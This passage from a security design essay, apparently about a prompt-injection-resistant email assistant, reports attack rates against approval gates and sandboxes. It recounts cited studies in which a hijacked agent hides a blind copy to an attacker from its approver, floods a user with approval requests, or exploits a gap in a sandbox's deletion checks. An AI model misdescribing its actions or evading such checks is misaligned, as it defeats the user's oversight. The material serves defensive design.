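| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that judges the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles, with files checked again before they run | 30.8% | 0% |
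| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox stopped 27 attacks that the gate had let through, so the checks alone account only for the fall to 30.8 per cent. The last row comes mainly from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 relevant attacks against the real one, five (7.6 per cent) had an effect. The simulation had also predicted five, but they were all different attacks, so the close match is partly luck.

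The refusals happened because the gate allowed work in the temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed changes only in the agent's working folder. Six tasks that the gate had approved therefore failed when they ran. The gate itself refused no harmless task. Alice's checker and sender could conflict in the same way if they kept separate lists of suppliers.

Jing also told three current models to ask for approval before doing anything dangerous, but no gate enforced this. In a smaller sample, the models let through 89.8 to 100 per cent of the disguised attacks. Jing counted a request for approval as letting the attack through, assuming that an agent might approve its own request, so these figures include some attacks that an attentive person would have stopped.

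These rates don't carry over directly to email. Some attackers got past the gate by writing a protected path in another form or reaching a file through a different program. Alice's checker receives a message number and looks up the address itself, so an attacker has much less to disguise.

The gate makes no model calls, and a check took only a few milliseconds while the log was short. But when eight programs wrote to the log at once, 31 per cent of the records disappeared. Jing fixed this by adding a lock, which made each write about 4.5 times slower. Twenty readers writing to one queue could lose handoffs in the same way, and Alice would never learn that those messages had arrived.

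### When the checker has to ask Alice

Some proposals, such as sending an invoice to a new accountant, will fall outside the rules. The checker can ask Alice to approve them, but her approval protects her only if she sees the action that will actually happen.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, give an example in which a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent, under an attacker's control, blind-copies the attacker and leaves this out of its description. All 15 language models tested as approvers approved the email when they saw the agent's description, but refused it when they saw a summary that ordinary code had built from the email itself. Over a wider set of attacks, showing the models the code-built summary raised the share of attacks they caught from 30 to 98 per cent. The models also refused 16 per cent of harmless actions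 that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how often Alice would notice a strange address. Kodathala and colleagues also simulated an agent that floods a person with requests, and the agent still got a harmful action approved in 45 to 60 per cent of trials. The checker should therefore build the summary itself and limit how many questions it asks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that even a careful user can miss data hidden in invisible characters, and that reviewing an email by voice is harder than reading it.

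### What can still go wrong

A reader can still report a false time. If Bob's message quotes an earlier email from the attacker, the quoted text may make the reader report an hour that Bob never suggested. If Alice is free at that hour, the checker approves the booking. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in APPA, where a malicious reader "can still select an allowed false value".

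Restricting a model to fixed answers doesn't make those answers reliable. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that can only choose among answers the programmer provides. Common injections changed none of its correct answers in 10,240 tests, but short texts tailored to the model flipped 43 per cent of its answers about new documents. The assistant can limit the harm by sending Bob a confirmation that states the time, which he can check against what he asked for.

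Another message might say, "Can we meet once the parts have arrived, unless Dana has already cancelled the order?" No combination of slots expresses this, so the reader has to choose "other" and Alice gets the message herself. Engineers could instead have a separate model read that one message and draft a reply to its sender, without access to other mail. Alice should approve such drafts before they go out, because they are sent in her name and a supplier could make one say that she accepts a higher price. This risk remains even though the design seems to pass the total-compromise test, since an attacker would only receive text that they had influenced themselves.

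Free text can also cause a leak when nobody is attacking. Bob may tell Alice about a hospital appointment on Thursday and ask her not to tell the others. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied how one model summarizes such information for another. Summaries limited to 25 words kept nearly all the facts needed for the task but preserved the restrictions on sharing much less well. The restrictions scored about 0.57 on a scale where 1 means that every restriction survived, compared with about 0.80 in summaries without a limit. Adding a separate field listing who may receive the information prevented every leak in 48 tests on each of two models. When the researchers put the wrong people in that field, 44 of 48 tests leaked. The harness should therefore fill in the field by a fixed rule, such as "only Alice and the sender", rather than leave it to the reader.

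The most serious danger may be a limit that exists only in the design document. The missing memory limit on qmail-local was one example, and Jing found a similar gap. The sandbox blocked changes to files outside the agent's folder on every drive, but it blocked deletions only on the drive that held the folder. A test command deleted a decoy on another drive without warning. In the simulation, Jing had assumed that a sandbox that blocks writing to a file also blocks deleting it.

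The compromise table for Alice's assistant likewise holds only if a reader can contact nothing except its model, the fetcher's login can't send mail, and no other program will act on what the assistant stores. The last condition is easy to break. Santos-Grueiro warns that text copied as harmless data becomes dangerous again when another agent reads it, as Carol's assistant might when it opens a forwarded invoice.

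Engineers can test these limits by trying to break them, for example by running a reader that attempts to open a network connection. Jing's tests exposed four programming errors that design review had missed. One error made the gate refuse every action of certain kinds, and the refusals were mistaken for caution until somebody noticed that the feature didn't work.

### Tasks the design serves badly

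The assistant works well for requests that fit a short form, such as bookings, invoices and common questions. It works badly when the content of an email should decide what happens next, or when Alice wants to answer a stranger's question from her other recent mail, a leak-prone task that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. In the second case, one model has to read both the question and the other mail, and no rule about recipients would prevent a leak, because the stranger is the correct recipient. Alice would have to choose which messages the model may use, or read the reply before it goes out.

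"Do whatever my manager asks" is harder still. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) compares pairs of professional emails that differ in one clause, such as an appeal to an already approved agreement. Two injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where guessing gives 0.5. Whether the assistant should act depends on what the user has delegated, which the email can't establish. The checker can verify that a message came from the manager's address, allow only the actions on a list Alice has written, and hold anything else for her to decide.

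Answering a question such as "What is the status of Project A?" takes information from many senders. If one model combines their messages into a paragraph, any one sender can distort the whole answer. The assistant could instead show Alice a separate summary of each message, with the sender's name beside it. That keeps one sender from changing what another appears to have written, but Alice has to combine the summaries herself.

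The design also handles new contacts poorly. If Bob writes, "Please send the invoice to my colleague instead," the checker has to ask Alice about an unfamiliar address, and only she can find out whether the colleague exists. Alice can add rules for recurring requests, but each rule gives strangers another action they can trigger. If most of her twenty messages end up under "other", the assistant does little for her beyond sorting her inbox.
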